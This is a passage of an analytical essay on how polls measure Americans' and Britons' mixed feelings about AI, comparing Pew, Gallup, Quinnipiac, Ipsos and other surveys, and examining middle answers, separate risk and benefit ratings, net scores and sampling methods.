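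Counting only matching pairs of hopes and fears would miss someone who hopes that AI will help to cure diseases and fears that it will take her job, because her hope and fear are about different things. Counting everyone who expressed any hope and any fear would include her, but it would also include most people in an interview that asked for both. An open question that asks for neither avoids this problem but misses people who hold both views and mention only one. Researchers can narrow the range of estimates by asking the open question before the separate ratings, so that the ratings can't influence the written answers.

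## National polls that ask for one overall verdict

A national poll may have to cover an election, inflation and a war, which leaves little room for open questions or paired ratings of AI. Most pollsters therefore ask for a single verdict. The best-known example is Pew's question about concern and excitement, which Pew has asked Americans six times since 2021.

### Pew's question from 2021 to 2026

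Pew asks how the "increased use" of AI in daily life makes people feel. Respondents can choose "more excited", "more concerned" or "equally", but not "neither" or "not sure". The first two answers appear in random order, and "equally" always comes last. Online respondents who fit none of the three can only skip the question, and Pew counts telephone respondents who say they don't know as giving no answer. Only about 1% of respondents skip the question or say they don't know.

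The words "increased use" make this a question about change, so someone who likes the AI they already have but doesn't want more can honestly give the same answer, "more concerned than excited", as someone who dislikes AI altogether.

The full series from Pew Research Center runs as follows.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
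| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. The share answering "more concerned" rose 14 points, while "equally" fell ten and "more excited" fell five. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only about two weeks before the December survey, so most respondents had probably never used a chatbot of that kind.

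Changes in method don't explain the jump. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition of them, which it dropped the following year. The answers hardly differed between those two surveys, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same wording. Pew ran its surveys entirely online until June 2024 and has since added some telephone interviews, but the jump happened before that change.

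The table shows only net changes, so it does not establish that a tenth of the public went from mixed feelings to worry in 2023. Some people may have moved from "more excited" to "equally" while a larger number moved from "equally" to "more concerned". Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could trace the people who answered both times, but readers cannot do this from the published percentages.

Stable national percentages can also hide changes within age groups. The national figures for 2023 and 2026 are almost identical, but two age groups moved in opposite directions, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. In the older group, the share who were "more excited" rose only from 7% to 8%, so most of the change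 must have been toward the middle answer, which grew from about a third to about 45%. The share giving the middle answer shrank among adults under 30.

### What the 37% contains

In June 2026, 37% of Americans said they were equally concerned and excited. This figure does not measure the share of people with mixed feelings, which could be higher or lower.

The figure includes people like Owen, who feel little either way, and leaves out everyone with strong but unequal feelings on both sides. These errors bias the figure in opposite directions, and the topline doesn't show which is larger.

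The table uses invented numbers to show how far the true share could be from 37%. Each row is based on an assumption about how much of each answer group has strong feelings on both sides.

| Of those who said "equally" (37%) | Of the "more concerned" (52%) | Of the "more excited" (9%) | Ambivalent share of all adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| 80% | 40% | 40% | 54% |

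None of these rows is absurd. The total depends more on the "more concerned" group than on the "equally" group because the "more concerned" group is bigger. If an extra tenth of the "more concerned" have real hopes, the total rises by 5.2 points, compared with 3.7 points for an extra tenth of the "equally" group. A researcher who followed up only the people who chose "equally" would therefore miss the larger source of uncertainty.

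### Other ways to word the middle

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026) reports that in May 2026, 52% chose equal amounts, 39% more harm and 9% more good. Gallup takes this as a sign that many Americans recognise both benefits and risks. Many probably do, but someone who thinks AI has so far done little harm and little good could also choose "equal amounts". The question is also about what AI does, not how people feel, so a person could give this answer without having mixed feelings.

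The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asks people to predict AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. Its report *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that in February and March 2026, 17% expected the impact to be positive, 42% negative and 32% equally both, while about 9% had no view or did not answer. A second wave in June and July, reported in the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found 18% positive, 39% negative and 35% equally both, with 8% having no view or not answering.

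In Annenberg's summer wave, 37% of people who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month chose the middle answer, "equally", compared with 22% of those who had not used it at all. Non-users were more likely to have no view (15% against 5%). This suggests that the middle group isn't mainly people who have never thought about AI, at least when a survey also records those who are unsure, but it doesn't show that the heavy users in that group had strong feelings.

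The same survey gives some evidence that people with a negative overall verdict can still be hopeful about AI. In the first wave, 72% of heavy users expected AI to benefit medical research, but 66% did not give a negative overall verdict (23% were positive, 38% chose "equally" and 5% had no view). At least 6% must therefore have expected AI to be good for medical research and bad for the country. The true figure is probably higher, because it would be 6% only if every heavy user without a negative verdict expected AI to benefit medical research. Among all adults, 57% expected this benefit, so at least 40% expected it without giving a positive overall verdict. As in Denise's case at the start, it is difficult to tell whether such people are ambivalent about AI or just have different views of its different uses.

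In February, Pew partly fixed the problem with its middle answer by adding "not sure" to its questions about AI's impact. *Americans predict AI's impact on society, them will be more negative* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 31% expected an equally positive and negative impact on society and 13% were unsure. A single middle answer might have combined these into a group of up to 44%, nearly a third of whom had no view. For the impact on respondents personally, the equivalent group would have been 46%, about two-fifths of whom had no view.

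The repair removes people without an opinion, but it still puts Denise and Owen in the same group. For someone who expects AI to make little difference either way, the closest answer is "equally positive and negative". YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead offered "neither positive nor negative" in a question about AI's effects on society, and 16% chose it. This is about half of Pew's 31%, which might mean that many people who chose Pew's middle answer expect both good and bad effects. But YouGov used an opt-in sample six months before Pew's poll, so the gap is only weak evidence. The "mixed" answer that most Americans give Ipsos about AI's impact today is even vaguer. In the same poll, 35% called the impact negative and 10% positive.

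Pollsters already separate "both" from "neither" on other subjects. In October 2026, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trust to handle various issues, and offered "both equally" and "neither" as separate answers. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans, 6% both equally and 49% neither. A single answer such as "no difference" would have combined the last two groups into a middle group of about 55%, hiding the fact that most of them trusted neither party. A question about hope and worry could offer the same two answers at almost no extra cost.

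### Polls with no middle answer

Some pollsters, such as Quinnipiac University, make people choose whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in "your day-to-day life". In its March 2026 poll, which called randomly generated telephone numbers, 55% said more harm, 34% said more good and 11% gave no opinion (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A year earlier the figures were 44%, 38% and 18%. The share without an opinion was 5% among people who say they know a great deal about AI and 17% among those who say they know hardly anything, so having no opinion is more like a "don't know" than a middle answer.

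In ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. This leaves about 1% who did neither.

| Poll in 2026 | What people judged | Positive | Negative | Middle | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center, June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | 37% | 1% |
| Gallup, May | Good and harm to society | 9% | 39% | 52% | not reported |
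| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Good and harm in day-to-day life | 34% | 55% | none | 11% |
| ABC News, October | Good or bad for society | 42% | 57% | none | about 1% |

The positive share varies far more (9% to 42%) than the negative share (39% to 57%). If people in the middle split in the same way as everyone else, removing the middle answer would leave the balance between positive and negative answers unchanged, as it usually did in Schuman and Presser's experiments. In Gallup's poll, people who saw more harm outnumbered those who saw more good by more than four to one. Under that assumption, a forced choice should produce roughly 81% negative and 19% positive answers.

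The ABC News poll, which also asked about society, found a split of 57% to 42%. Its negative share was 18 points larger than Gallup's, and its positive share was 33 points larger. If the two polls were otherwise equivalent, nearly two-thirds of Gallup's middle group would lean towards "good". The Monmouth and Rethink Priorities polls of 2023 differed in a similar way. The Rethink Priorities poll had a much smaller middle group, and only the share expecting more good than harm was larger than in the Monmouth poll.

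The polls also used different panels, five months apart, and calling AI "good" may commit a person to less than saying it does more good than harm. A split ballot with and without the middle answer would isolate the effect of that answer. Until someone runs one, Pew's ratio of more than five to one is a poor guide to how the whole public leans, because it leaves out more than a third of people, many of whom may lean the other way.

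### Questions about concern alone

A question that asks only about concern avoids the problem of the middle but creates another. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and found that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The headline combined the first two groups into 73%.

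A respondent can be "somewhat concerned" without thinking the threat is likely. A person who puts the chance of disaster at 1% could reasonably choose this answer, given what is at stake, and so could a person who puts it at 40% but prefers not to dwell on it. The question also contains two hedges, "could" and "potentially", and few people would rule out even the possibility that future AI will be a threat.

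In an article for Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) writes that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. If "a risk" means any risk at all, this is fair, and the figure may even be too low, because someone can believe in a small risk without being very concerned about it. But the figure does not show that 73% think the risk is large. When ABC News and its partners asked about the size of the risk a few weeks later, 33% said there was a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI.

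In a YouGov survey that used a stronger verb, a lower share of people, 41%, were very or somewhat concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. AI is a technology, so on a strict reading at least as many people should worry about "a technology" as about AI. The lower result suggests that people are less likely to express concern when a question says "will" than when it says "could potentially", although the difference may also come from other factors, such as YouGov sampling online and Quinnipiac by telephone.

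It is also unclear what people are concerned about. In the September poll, Quinnipiac University also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments when they answered a question about "future AI systems". Concern also does not imply support for the most drastic response, since only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

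The main weakness of a single verdict as a measure of mixed feelings is that it doesn't show whether worried people are also hopeful. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University, 80% of adults were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general, and 34% of all those polled expected it to do more good than harm in their daily lives. The two shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of adults gave both answers. That is at least two in five of those who expected more good than harm. A reader who saw only the 80% might have counted the people who gave both answers as opponents.

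Concern about AI in general also differs from feeling personally threatened by it. In the same poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, even though 70% of all adults expected it to reduce job opportunities.

### The case for a single question

Roser makes a strong case that the choice of question matters less than all this suggests. He looked for recent high-quality surveys with different wordings and chose the five polls in the table above. All five used probability samples. Four drew on online panels of randomly recruited members, and Quinnipiac polled by telephone. All five found more negative than positive views of AI.

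The agreement is impressive because the polls differ so much. One asks about feelings, two about harm and good, one about the future of the country and one about whether AI is good or bad for society. Three of the five offer a middle answer. Even the smallest gap between negative and positive answers, 15 points in the ABC News poll, is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 2,545 adults. That poll used the opposites "good" and "bad", so the result can't depend on "concerned" being an easier word to agree with than "excited". The pattern also appears in both parties. Roser notes that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited, while only about one in ten in either party is more excited than concerned.

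Single questions also give similar results when different organisations ask them in similar ways. In February 2026, Pew found that 40% expected AI's impact on society over 20 years to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equally both. Annenberg's survey, which began on the same day, used a separate panel and asked about the United States over ten years. It found 42% negative, 17% positive and 32% equally both.

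Individual answers are less stable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its waves, about four months apart, and the correlation between their first and second answers on AI's impact was 0.64. Some of these people must really have changed their minds. Commentators at The Argument, a magazine that polls voters, describe opinion on AI as still forming. But when people change their answers in both directions, most of the changes cancel out in the national percentages. The negative share in Annenberg's survey fell by only about two points between the waves, which chance could easily explain. A noisy question is therefore good enough for a pollster who wants to measure public opinion rather than any one person's view.

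Another argument for keeping these questions is that they show trends. A question becomes more useful each time a pollster repeats it, and Pew's series is valuable because it covers the arrival of chatbots with almost unchanged wording. A better question introduced in 2026 would have no earlier results to compare with. But the apparent trend depends on the series. Gallup found that the share seeing more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%. In Pew's survey, the share who were more concerned went from 52% to 50% and back to 52%. Both series dip and recover, but Gallup's results look like attitudes improving for two years and then sharply worsening, while Pew's barely change.

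Interviewing time matters most in surveys that cover many subjects and countries. The World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, includes one question on whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* used this question to compare 40,960 people in 24 national samples, and found that optimism about science and technology in general was the best predictor of a favourable view of AI. It also sorted people into 11 groups by their wider values, and the share with a favourable view ranged only from 49% to 62% across the groups. A second question would have taken interviewing time in every country and added nothing to these findings about the overall verdict. *Conditional Values* acknowledges that a single broad evaluation can't capture everything people expect from AI.

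Finally, many decisions require people to weigh the good against the bad, and a bipolar question asks them to do that. A researcher with only separate ratings has to do the weighing for them to find out which way they lean. If a man rates his hope at 8 and his worry at 6, subtracting one from the other classes him as an optimist. But he may use the two scales differently, or care more about avoiding a disaster than about gaining a benefit of the same size. He can judge better than the researcher whether his hope outweighs his worry, so his own verdict is better evidence for a government that wants to know whether the public would welcome more AI.

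### What agreement between the polls leaves open

The five polls show that negative verdicts on AI outnumber positive ones in the United States, but not by how much. The gap is 43 points in Pew's survey, 30 in Gallup's, 21 in both Annenberg's and Quinnipiac's, and 15 in the ABC News poll.

Even the direction of opinion depends on what people are judging. When ABC News and its partners asked whether AI is good or bad for respondents personally, 50% said good and 49% said bad. In a Fox News poll of voters, half called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it good for society in general (Balara, 2025, *How do voters feel about AI?*). Quinnipiac's respondents were almost evenly divided on health care, with 45% expecting more harm and 43% more good. "No matter how you ask" is too strong as a general claim, though it holds for the five questions Roser compares.

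The polls also don't measure how strongly people feel. Roser points out that 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society and only 2% call it "extremely good". These figures show that people with extreme, one-sided views are mostly negative. Roser concludes that people with strong feelings are mostly negative, but a scale from good to bad can't support this, because strong feelings on both sides pull a person towards the middle. Someone with a hope of 9 and a worry of 9 feels more strongly about AI than most people, yet would probably choose one of the milder answers.

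The largest gap in the evidence is how much good the people who give negative verdicts see in AI. All five results would look the same whether nearly everyone on the negative side saw no good in AI or most of them had substantial hopes and slightly larger fears. Roser grants that many people find AI's prospects exciting, but the polls can't show how many of them are also in the concerned majority.

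This also limits what anyone can learn from the jump in 2023. Pew's question would have recorded the same change whether Americans became more concerned than excited because they grew more afraid of AI or because they came to expect less from it. Roser argues that the AI industry will have to take people's concerns more seriously if it wants to earn their trust. Safer products might win back some of those who grew more afraid, but would still leave those who came to expect less unexcited.

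## Surveys that ask about benefits and risks separately

Researchers who studied attitudes to science had to measure mixed feelings long before anyone polled the public about AI. In the 1990s the US National Science Board reported two indexes of what Americans thought of science. The index of scientific promise combined answers to favourable statements, such as that science makes life healthier and more comfortable. The index of scientific reservations combined answers to unfavourable ones, such as that science makes our way of life change too fast. A person could score high on both, so the board could report widespread optimism without implying that the optimists had no doubts.

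Several surveys now ask about AI's benefits and risks separately. A question that mentions both but asks for one overall judgment does not do this. For example, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) compares countries on whether people think AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

### What two totals reveal about the overlap

In the 2026 wave of the Ipsos survey, an average of 50% of respondents across 32 countries agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous, and about as many agreed that such products and services make them excited. Britons were much warier, with 62% nervous and 29% excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*.

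As an illustration, suppose that 53% of people are excited and 52% are nervous, which is close to the averages for 2025 that Stanford HAI charts. By the same reasoning as for Anthropic's figures on hopes and job worries, between 5% and 52% of people must be in both groups. In general, if a share *a* is excited and a share *b* is nervous, the share who are both lies between these limits:

- at least *a* + *b* − 1, or 0 if that is negative
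- at most the smaller of *a* and *b*

A range from 5% to 52% is almost useless as an estimate. But the totals do determine how far the share of people who feel both exceeds the share who feel neither. The difference is always *a* + *b* − 1, which is 5 percentage points here, so the share who feel neither ranges from 0% if 5% feel both to 47% if 52% feel both.

This matters for Ipsos's claim that it is "increasingly" the same people who feel excited and nervous. Ipsos gives no figure for the overlap. If the claim is right and a large share of people feel both, like Denise, then a similarly large share must feel neither, like Owen, since the two totals for 2026 add up to about 100%. To show that the overlap is increasing, Ipsos would need to publish it for at least two years. Ipsos (2024) similarly described people around the world as both excited and nervous, based on totals of 53% and 50%.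 That fairly describes the public as a whole, but the totals would be the same if only 3% of individuals felt both.

Totals for separate countries can narrow the range. In a hypothetical pair of countries of equal size, 80% of people in the first are excited and 40% are nervous, so between 20% and 40% must be both. In the second, 26% are excited and 64% are nervous, so at most 26% are both. Together the countries have the same 53% and 52% as before, but the overlap must now lie between 10% and 33%. The same calculation could be done for the whole survey with the full table of Ipsos countries. The range would still be wide, and only a cross-tabulation would give the actual figure.

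In the Ipsos figures that Stanford HAI charts, the share of people who were nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, when chatbots arrived. Even so, the share who thought that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose slightly, from 52% to 54%. The simplest explanation is that people also came to see more good in AI, but Ipsos has no figure for excitement in 2022 that could confirm this. The set of countries also changed a little between the two years.

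### Benefit and concern for each use of AI

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, survey people about specific uses of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* covers the second wave, in which 3,513 UK residents rated how beneficial they thought each of eight uses would be and, separately, how concerned they were about it. They responded in October and November 2024. For six of the uses, the table gives the published shares of people who considered the use beneficial and who were concerned about it, followed by the limits these figures place on the share who gave both answers.

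| Use of AI | Beneficial | Concerned | Both, at least | Both, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% | 30% | 39% |
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% | 10% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 55% | 58% | 13% | 55% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 47% | 59% | 6% | 47% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% | 20% | 45% |
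| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% | 0% | 36% |

Nearly everyone thinks facial recognition is beneficial, so at least three-quarters of the people who are concerned about it must think so too. Both answers are about a single use of AI, so they can't reflect hope about one technology and worry about another.

The two ratings aren't exact counterparts, however, because seeing a technology as beneficial is a belief about its effects, while concern is closer to a feeling. People may think that facial recognition helps the police and still worry about it without feeling torn, just as they may approve of surgery and worry about an operation.

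The survey also let respondents tick as many items as they liked from lists of possible benefits and concerns for each use. For facial recognition, 89% ticked speed as a benefit and 57% ticked the risk that police will rely too much on the technology, so at least 46% ticked both. Yet only 39% had said they were fairly or very concerned about facial recognition overall, so at least 18% ticked over-reliance without reporting that level of concern. People will acknowledge a drawback when they see it on a list, even if it doesn't trouble them much. A researcher who counted everyone who ticked at least one benefit and one concern would greatly overestimate ambivalence.

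Separate ratings are most useful here for explaining change. Between the first wave, in 2022/23, and the second, the share who thought each use was beneficial stayed about the same, except for a slight increase for facial recognition. But concern rose, for example from 44% to 59% for welfare assessments. Pew's single question left it unclear which feeling had changed in 2023, whereas the British ratings suggest that people became more worried but still expected about as much benefit.

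The Ada Lovelace Institute treats changes between the two waves as only indicative, because the first wave left out Northern Ireland and each wave surveyed different people. The institute reports that concern rose significantly for all six uses that appeared in both waves, but *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, published by NatCen, which carried out the fieldwork, names driverless cars as an exception.

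### How many Americans see high risks and high benefits

In June 2025, Pew Research Center asked people to rate AI's benefits and risks for society separately, each from very low to very high. Its *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57% rated the risks as high or very high, 25% rated the benefits as high or very high, and 15% did both. The first two figures alone would have allowed an overlap of anywhere from 0% to 25%. With the third, we can also calculate how many people gave a high rating to only the risks, only the benefits, or neither.

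| | Benefits high | Benefits not high | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risks high | 15% | 42% | 57% |
| Risks not high | 10% | 33% | 43% |
| All | 25% | 75% | 100% |

"Not high" includes people who answered medium or low, were not sure or did not answer.

In Pew's survey, people who rated the benefits of AI as high were only slightly more likely than everyone else to rate the risks as high (60% compared with 56%). If the two ratings were unrelated, about 14% of adults would rate both as high, which is almost exactly what Pew found. If the ratings instead followed bell curves with the correlation of −0.48 that Arees and colleagues found in Spain, only about 8% would. People who are unsure about everything push the correlation upward, because they count as "not high" on both ratings. Leaving out as many as 11% of adults for this reason makes the correlation slightly negative, but still very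 weak.

The same people also answered Pew's question about AI in daily life. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that 38% were equally concerned and excited. Even if everyone who rated both the benefits and the risks as high chose this answer, at least 23% of adults chose it without rating both as high. The middle answer therefore overstates the share of people who see both great benefits and great risks.

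But few of the others can be like Owen, if that means rating both benefits and risks as low. Only 6% of adults rated the risks as low or very low, so at most 6% rated both that way. At least 17% of adults, nearly half of the middle group, must therefore have been neither high on both nor low on both. They gave at least one medium rating, were unsure, or leaned one way on the ratings but not on the question about feelings. The four invented respondents help show what a question can miss, but many real people fall between them.

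The ratings also imply that a substantial part of the 50% who were more concerned than excited sees at least moderate benefits in AI, which the question about feelings could not show. Only 18% of adults rated AI's benefits as low or very low. Even if the concerned group included all of them, plus everyone who was unsure about the benefits or didn't answer, about a third of the group would be left, and these people must have rated the benefits as medium or high. The true share is probably larger, since some people who rated the benefits as low or were unsure must have given other answers about their feelings.

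These comparisons make sense only if the two kinds of question are about roughly the same thing. Someone may think that AI greatly benefits society and still dislike it in daily life. Pew could test whether they are by publishing the answers to the feelings question for each cell of the table.

The share of American adults who see both risks and benefits also depends heavily on the cutoff. About 15% see high levels of both, but 83% see at least medium risks and 66% see at least medium benefits, so between 49% and 66% must see at least medium levels of both. The 15% figure is the better estimate of ambivalence if ambivalence means strong evaluations on both sides.

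### When the second rating changes the conclusion

Pew's results by education show how misleading a single question can be.

| Education | More concerned than excited | Risks high | Benefits high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Postgraduate degree | 43% | 61% | 33% |
| College degree | 46% | 62% | 32% |
| Some college | 53% | 60% | 23% |
| High school or less | 54% | 51% | 20% |

Less educated Americans lean further towards concern about AI (first column), but people with a high school education or less are the least likely to rate its risks as high (second column). This is partly because 17% of them are not sure about the risks, compared with 5% of postgraduates. Among people who gave a rating, the two groups are almost equally likely to see high risks (62% and 65%). They differ more on whether the benefits are high (26% and 35%). Less educated people seem to lean further towards concern mainly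 because fewer of them expect AI to do much good.

A second survey supports this. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey from October 2025, which asked US adults how risky and how beneficial AI will be for society. People with a high school education or less were about as likely as those with at least a four-year degree to choose one of the top two answers for risk (48.3% and 48.1%), but less likely to do so for benefits (20.8% and 27.8%).

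When asked about society, 48.6% of adults chose one of the top two answers for risk and 25.5% did so for benefit. The share who did both could be anywhere from 0% to 25.5%, and Eom and colleagues do not report it. Including "somewhat" raises the totals to 85.6% and 75%, so at least 60.6% of adults see AI as both at least somewhat risky and at least somewhat beneficial to society. When people were asked about themselves, the top-two shares were closer, at 24.1% for risk and 25.3% for benefit.

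About half of the respondents called AI "somewhat beneficial" for society, which Eom and colleagues interpret as a large amount of ambivalence. But "somewhat beneficial" is the middle of a scale that measures only benefit. A person who chooses it sees moderate benefits and may see no risks, or enormous ones. The researchers also had each respondent's separate rating of risk, and could have used it to check how many of these people saw risks as well as benefits.

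The answer labels may also have affected the overlap. The report's text calls the top two answers "very" and "extremely" risky, while the table for AI in general calls them "mostly" and "very" risky. A technology can be both very risky and very beneficial, but "mostly risky" sounds more like a judgement that the risks outweigh the benefits. A person who has just chosen it may hesitate to call the same technology "mostly beneficial". If respondents saw "mostly", the two scales were less independent than they look.

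A more recent poll suggests that the parties have diverged on risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September 2026. Eleven months earlier, Eom and colleagues found almost no gap, with 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans choosing one of the top two answers for risk. The wording differs, which may explain some of the change. YouGov's headline also doesn't show whether the Americans who expect big benefits are the same ones whose concerns are rising.

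### Net scores

Researchers often combine the answers to the two questions by subtracting one from the other. The Ada Lovelace Institute subtracts each person's level of concern about a use of AI from their rating of its benefit, then averages the results to get a net benefit score for that use. A positive score means that benefit outweighs concern. Cancer risk assessment has the highest score (1.34), followed by facial recognition in policing (1.17). Language models score 0.38, robotic care assistants −0.07 and mental health chatbots −0.56.

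Subtracting one rating from the other gives Denise and Owen the same score again, as a total score on a questionnaire scale does. 55% of Britons consider robotic care assistants beneficial and 58% are concerned about them, but the score of −0.07 could be mistaken for a lack of strong feelings. The score for facial recognition looks like clear approval, although at least 30% of people both approve of it and are concerned about it.

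Net scores also don't show why they changed. Between the two waves, slightly more people saw a benefit in facial recognition, but concern grew faster, so the net score fell from 1.23 to 1.17. The same fall could have occurred because people saw less benefit.

The same problem affects comparisons between groups. The institute found that people on low incomes have lower net scores than people on higher incomes, even after allowing for age, education, digital skills and other differences. It suggests that they may worry about unfair or biased decisions, for example on loans and welfare, which is plausible for those uses. For language models, however, people on low incomes were less concerned than the public as a whole (42% against 47%), so a lower score probably reflects less perceived benefit rather than more concern. The problem is even clearer for people with few digital skills, who are less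 likely than the public to consider language models beneficial (41% against 63%) and also less likely to be concerned (38% against 47%). This may be because they have less to do with these tools, but a net score would make them look like critics.

In the Wisconsin survey, subtraction would hide a difference between age groups almost completely.

| Age | Top two answers for risk | Top two answers for benefit | Benefit minus risk |
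| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26 to 35 | 52.7% | 30.5% | −22.2 points |
| 65 and over | 44.1% | 20.0% | −24.1 points |

The two groups have nearly the same balance, but the younger one sees more risk and more benefit.

Subtraction also assumes that a point of benefit and a point of risk matter equally. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that they don't. The researchers surveyed 1,100 people in Germany about 71 short statements on what AI might do in the next decade, such as raising living standards or seeing humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 randomly chosen statements for risk, for benefit and for how positive or negative each was overall. The overall ratings let the researchers work out how the risk and benefit ratings combine.

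They averaged the answers for each statement and found that risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variation in the overall verdicts. Benefit had a weight of 0.71 and risk a weight of −0.50, so benefit counted about 1.4 times as much. Simply subtracting risk from benefit would therefore have ranked some statements differently from the respondents' own verdicts.

The 96.4% supports a case for asking only one question, because it means that an overall verdict summarises risk and benefit very well. But although researchers can predict the verdict from the two ratings, they can't recover the ratings from the verdict. The published weights also imply a correlation of only about −0.29 between the average risk and the average benefit of the 71 statements, so people often rated riskier statements as no less beneficial. The two ratings would predict any one person's verdict much less well,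 because these figures are averages over many people, in which individual quirks cancel out.

A net score does little harm if the researchers publish the two ratings next to it, as the Ada Lovelace Institute does. The institute has also published its full dataset, so anyone can count how many people rated both benefit and concern highly for each use of AI.

### The price of a second question

The most serious weakness of separate ratings is that some respondents tend to agree with any statement, and this affects the Ipsos figures most. If a tenth of respondents agreed with every statement regardless of content, they alone would produce a 10% overlap.

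The Wisconsin survey gives a rough idea of the size of the problem. Eom and colleagues asked people whether they agreed that the average person's life will get better because of AI's use in science and technology and, separately, that it will get worse. These statements are close to opposites, so about as many people should agree with the second as disagree with the first. But 34.9% agreed that AI will make life worse, and only 25.9% disagreed that it will make life better. At least 9% of respondents therefore agreed with the negative statement without disagreeing with the positive one. Some of them may have meant that life will get better in some ways and worse in others, but a habit of agreeing could produce the same result.

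Pew's scales, which run from very low to very high, avoid part of this problem, but some people may still choose high answers whatever the question. This habit is unlikely to explain the differences by education, because survey researchers usually find that less educated respondents agree more readily, and in Pew's survey these respondents gave fewer high ratings for both risks and benefits.

Asking about benefits and risks separately takes little extra interviewing time for one general pair of questions, but much more in a detailed survey. The British researchers asked for two ratings of each of eight uses, which made 16 questions before the lists of specific benefits and concerns. Every respondent saw every question, and the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that this forced it to cover fewer uses of AI than in the first wave. The German study covered 71 statements by giving each person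 a random selection of them. Fewer people rated each statement as a result, so the researchers know less about how opinions on any one of them differ between groups. A national pollster with little space could ask only a random half of the sample for the second rating. This would be enough to estimate the overlap, as long as that half answered both questions.

Comparisons between countries are harder to correct. People in some countries tend to agree more readily or choose more extreme answers, so a larger overlap in one country than in another may reflect how people use the scale. The net score is less affected by the tendency to agree. If people who agree with every statement add ten points to both excitement and nervousness in one country, subtracting one from the other cancels the effect, but the overlap grows by at least ten points. The net score may therefore be better for ranking countries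 by the balance of excitement and nervousness. Researchers who want to compare ambivalence need to measure how readily people agree, for example by including a pair of opposite statements in every country's survey.

Large gaps that run in opposite directions are safer to interpret. In 2026 the share of Britons who were nervous about AI was 12 points above the average of the 32 countries in the Ipsos survey, while the share who were excited was far below average. A tendency to agree or disagree with everything would have raised or lowered both shares together, so it can't explain gaps in opposite directions.

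## Forum polls, opt-in panels and probability samples

Pew drew its respondents at random from the whole country, so it could estimate that 15% of American adults see both high risks and high benefits in AI. If it had asked the readers of a technology forum the same two questions, it would have learned how common mixed views are among those readers, but little about anyone else.

### Three ways of finding respondents

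The cheapest method is to post a poll on a website and let any reader answer it. LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, surveys its readers this way. So do the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as possible with their time and money, and Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander.

Commercial pollsters often use an *opt-in panel*, a standing list of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster invites some of them to each survey, trying to match the make-up of the population. YouGov recruits its respondents this way.

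For a *probability sample*, researchers choose people at random, so nobody can volunteer. Pew Research Center randomly selects addresses from a list of all US home addresses and writes to them by post, as Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, explains in the center's *Q&A* (2026). Quinnipiac calls randomly generated telephone numbers.

Probability samples are partly self-selected too, because many people ignore Pew's letters or hang up on Quinnipiac. The three methods differ in how closely the decision to take part is tied to opinions about AI. Many LessWrong readers visit the site because they care about AI. People join an opt-in panel to earn money or give their views on many subjects, so their decision is less closely tied to those opinions, although people who dislike computers are less likely to join. Members of Pew's panel also answer questions on many subjects, and those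 reluctant to take surveys online can answer by telephone.

### What weighting can repair

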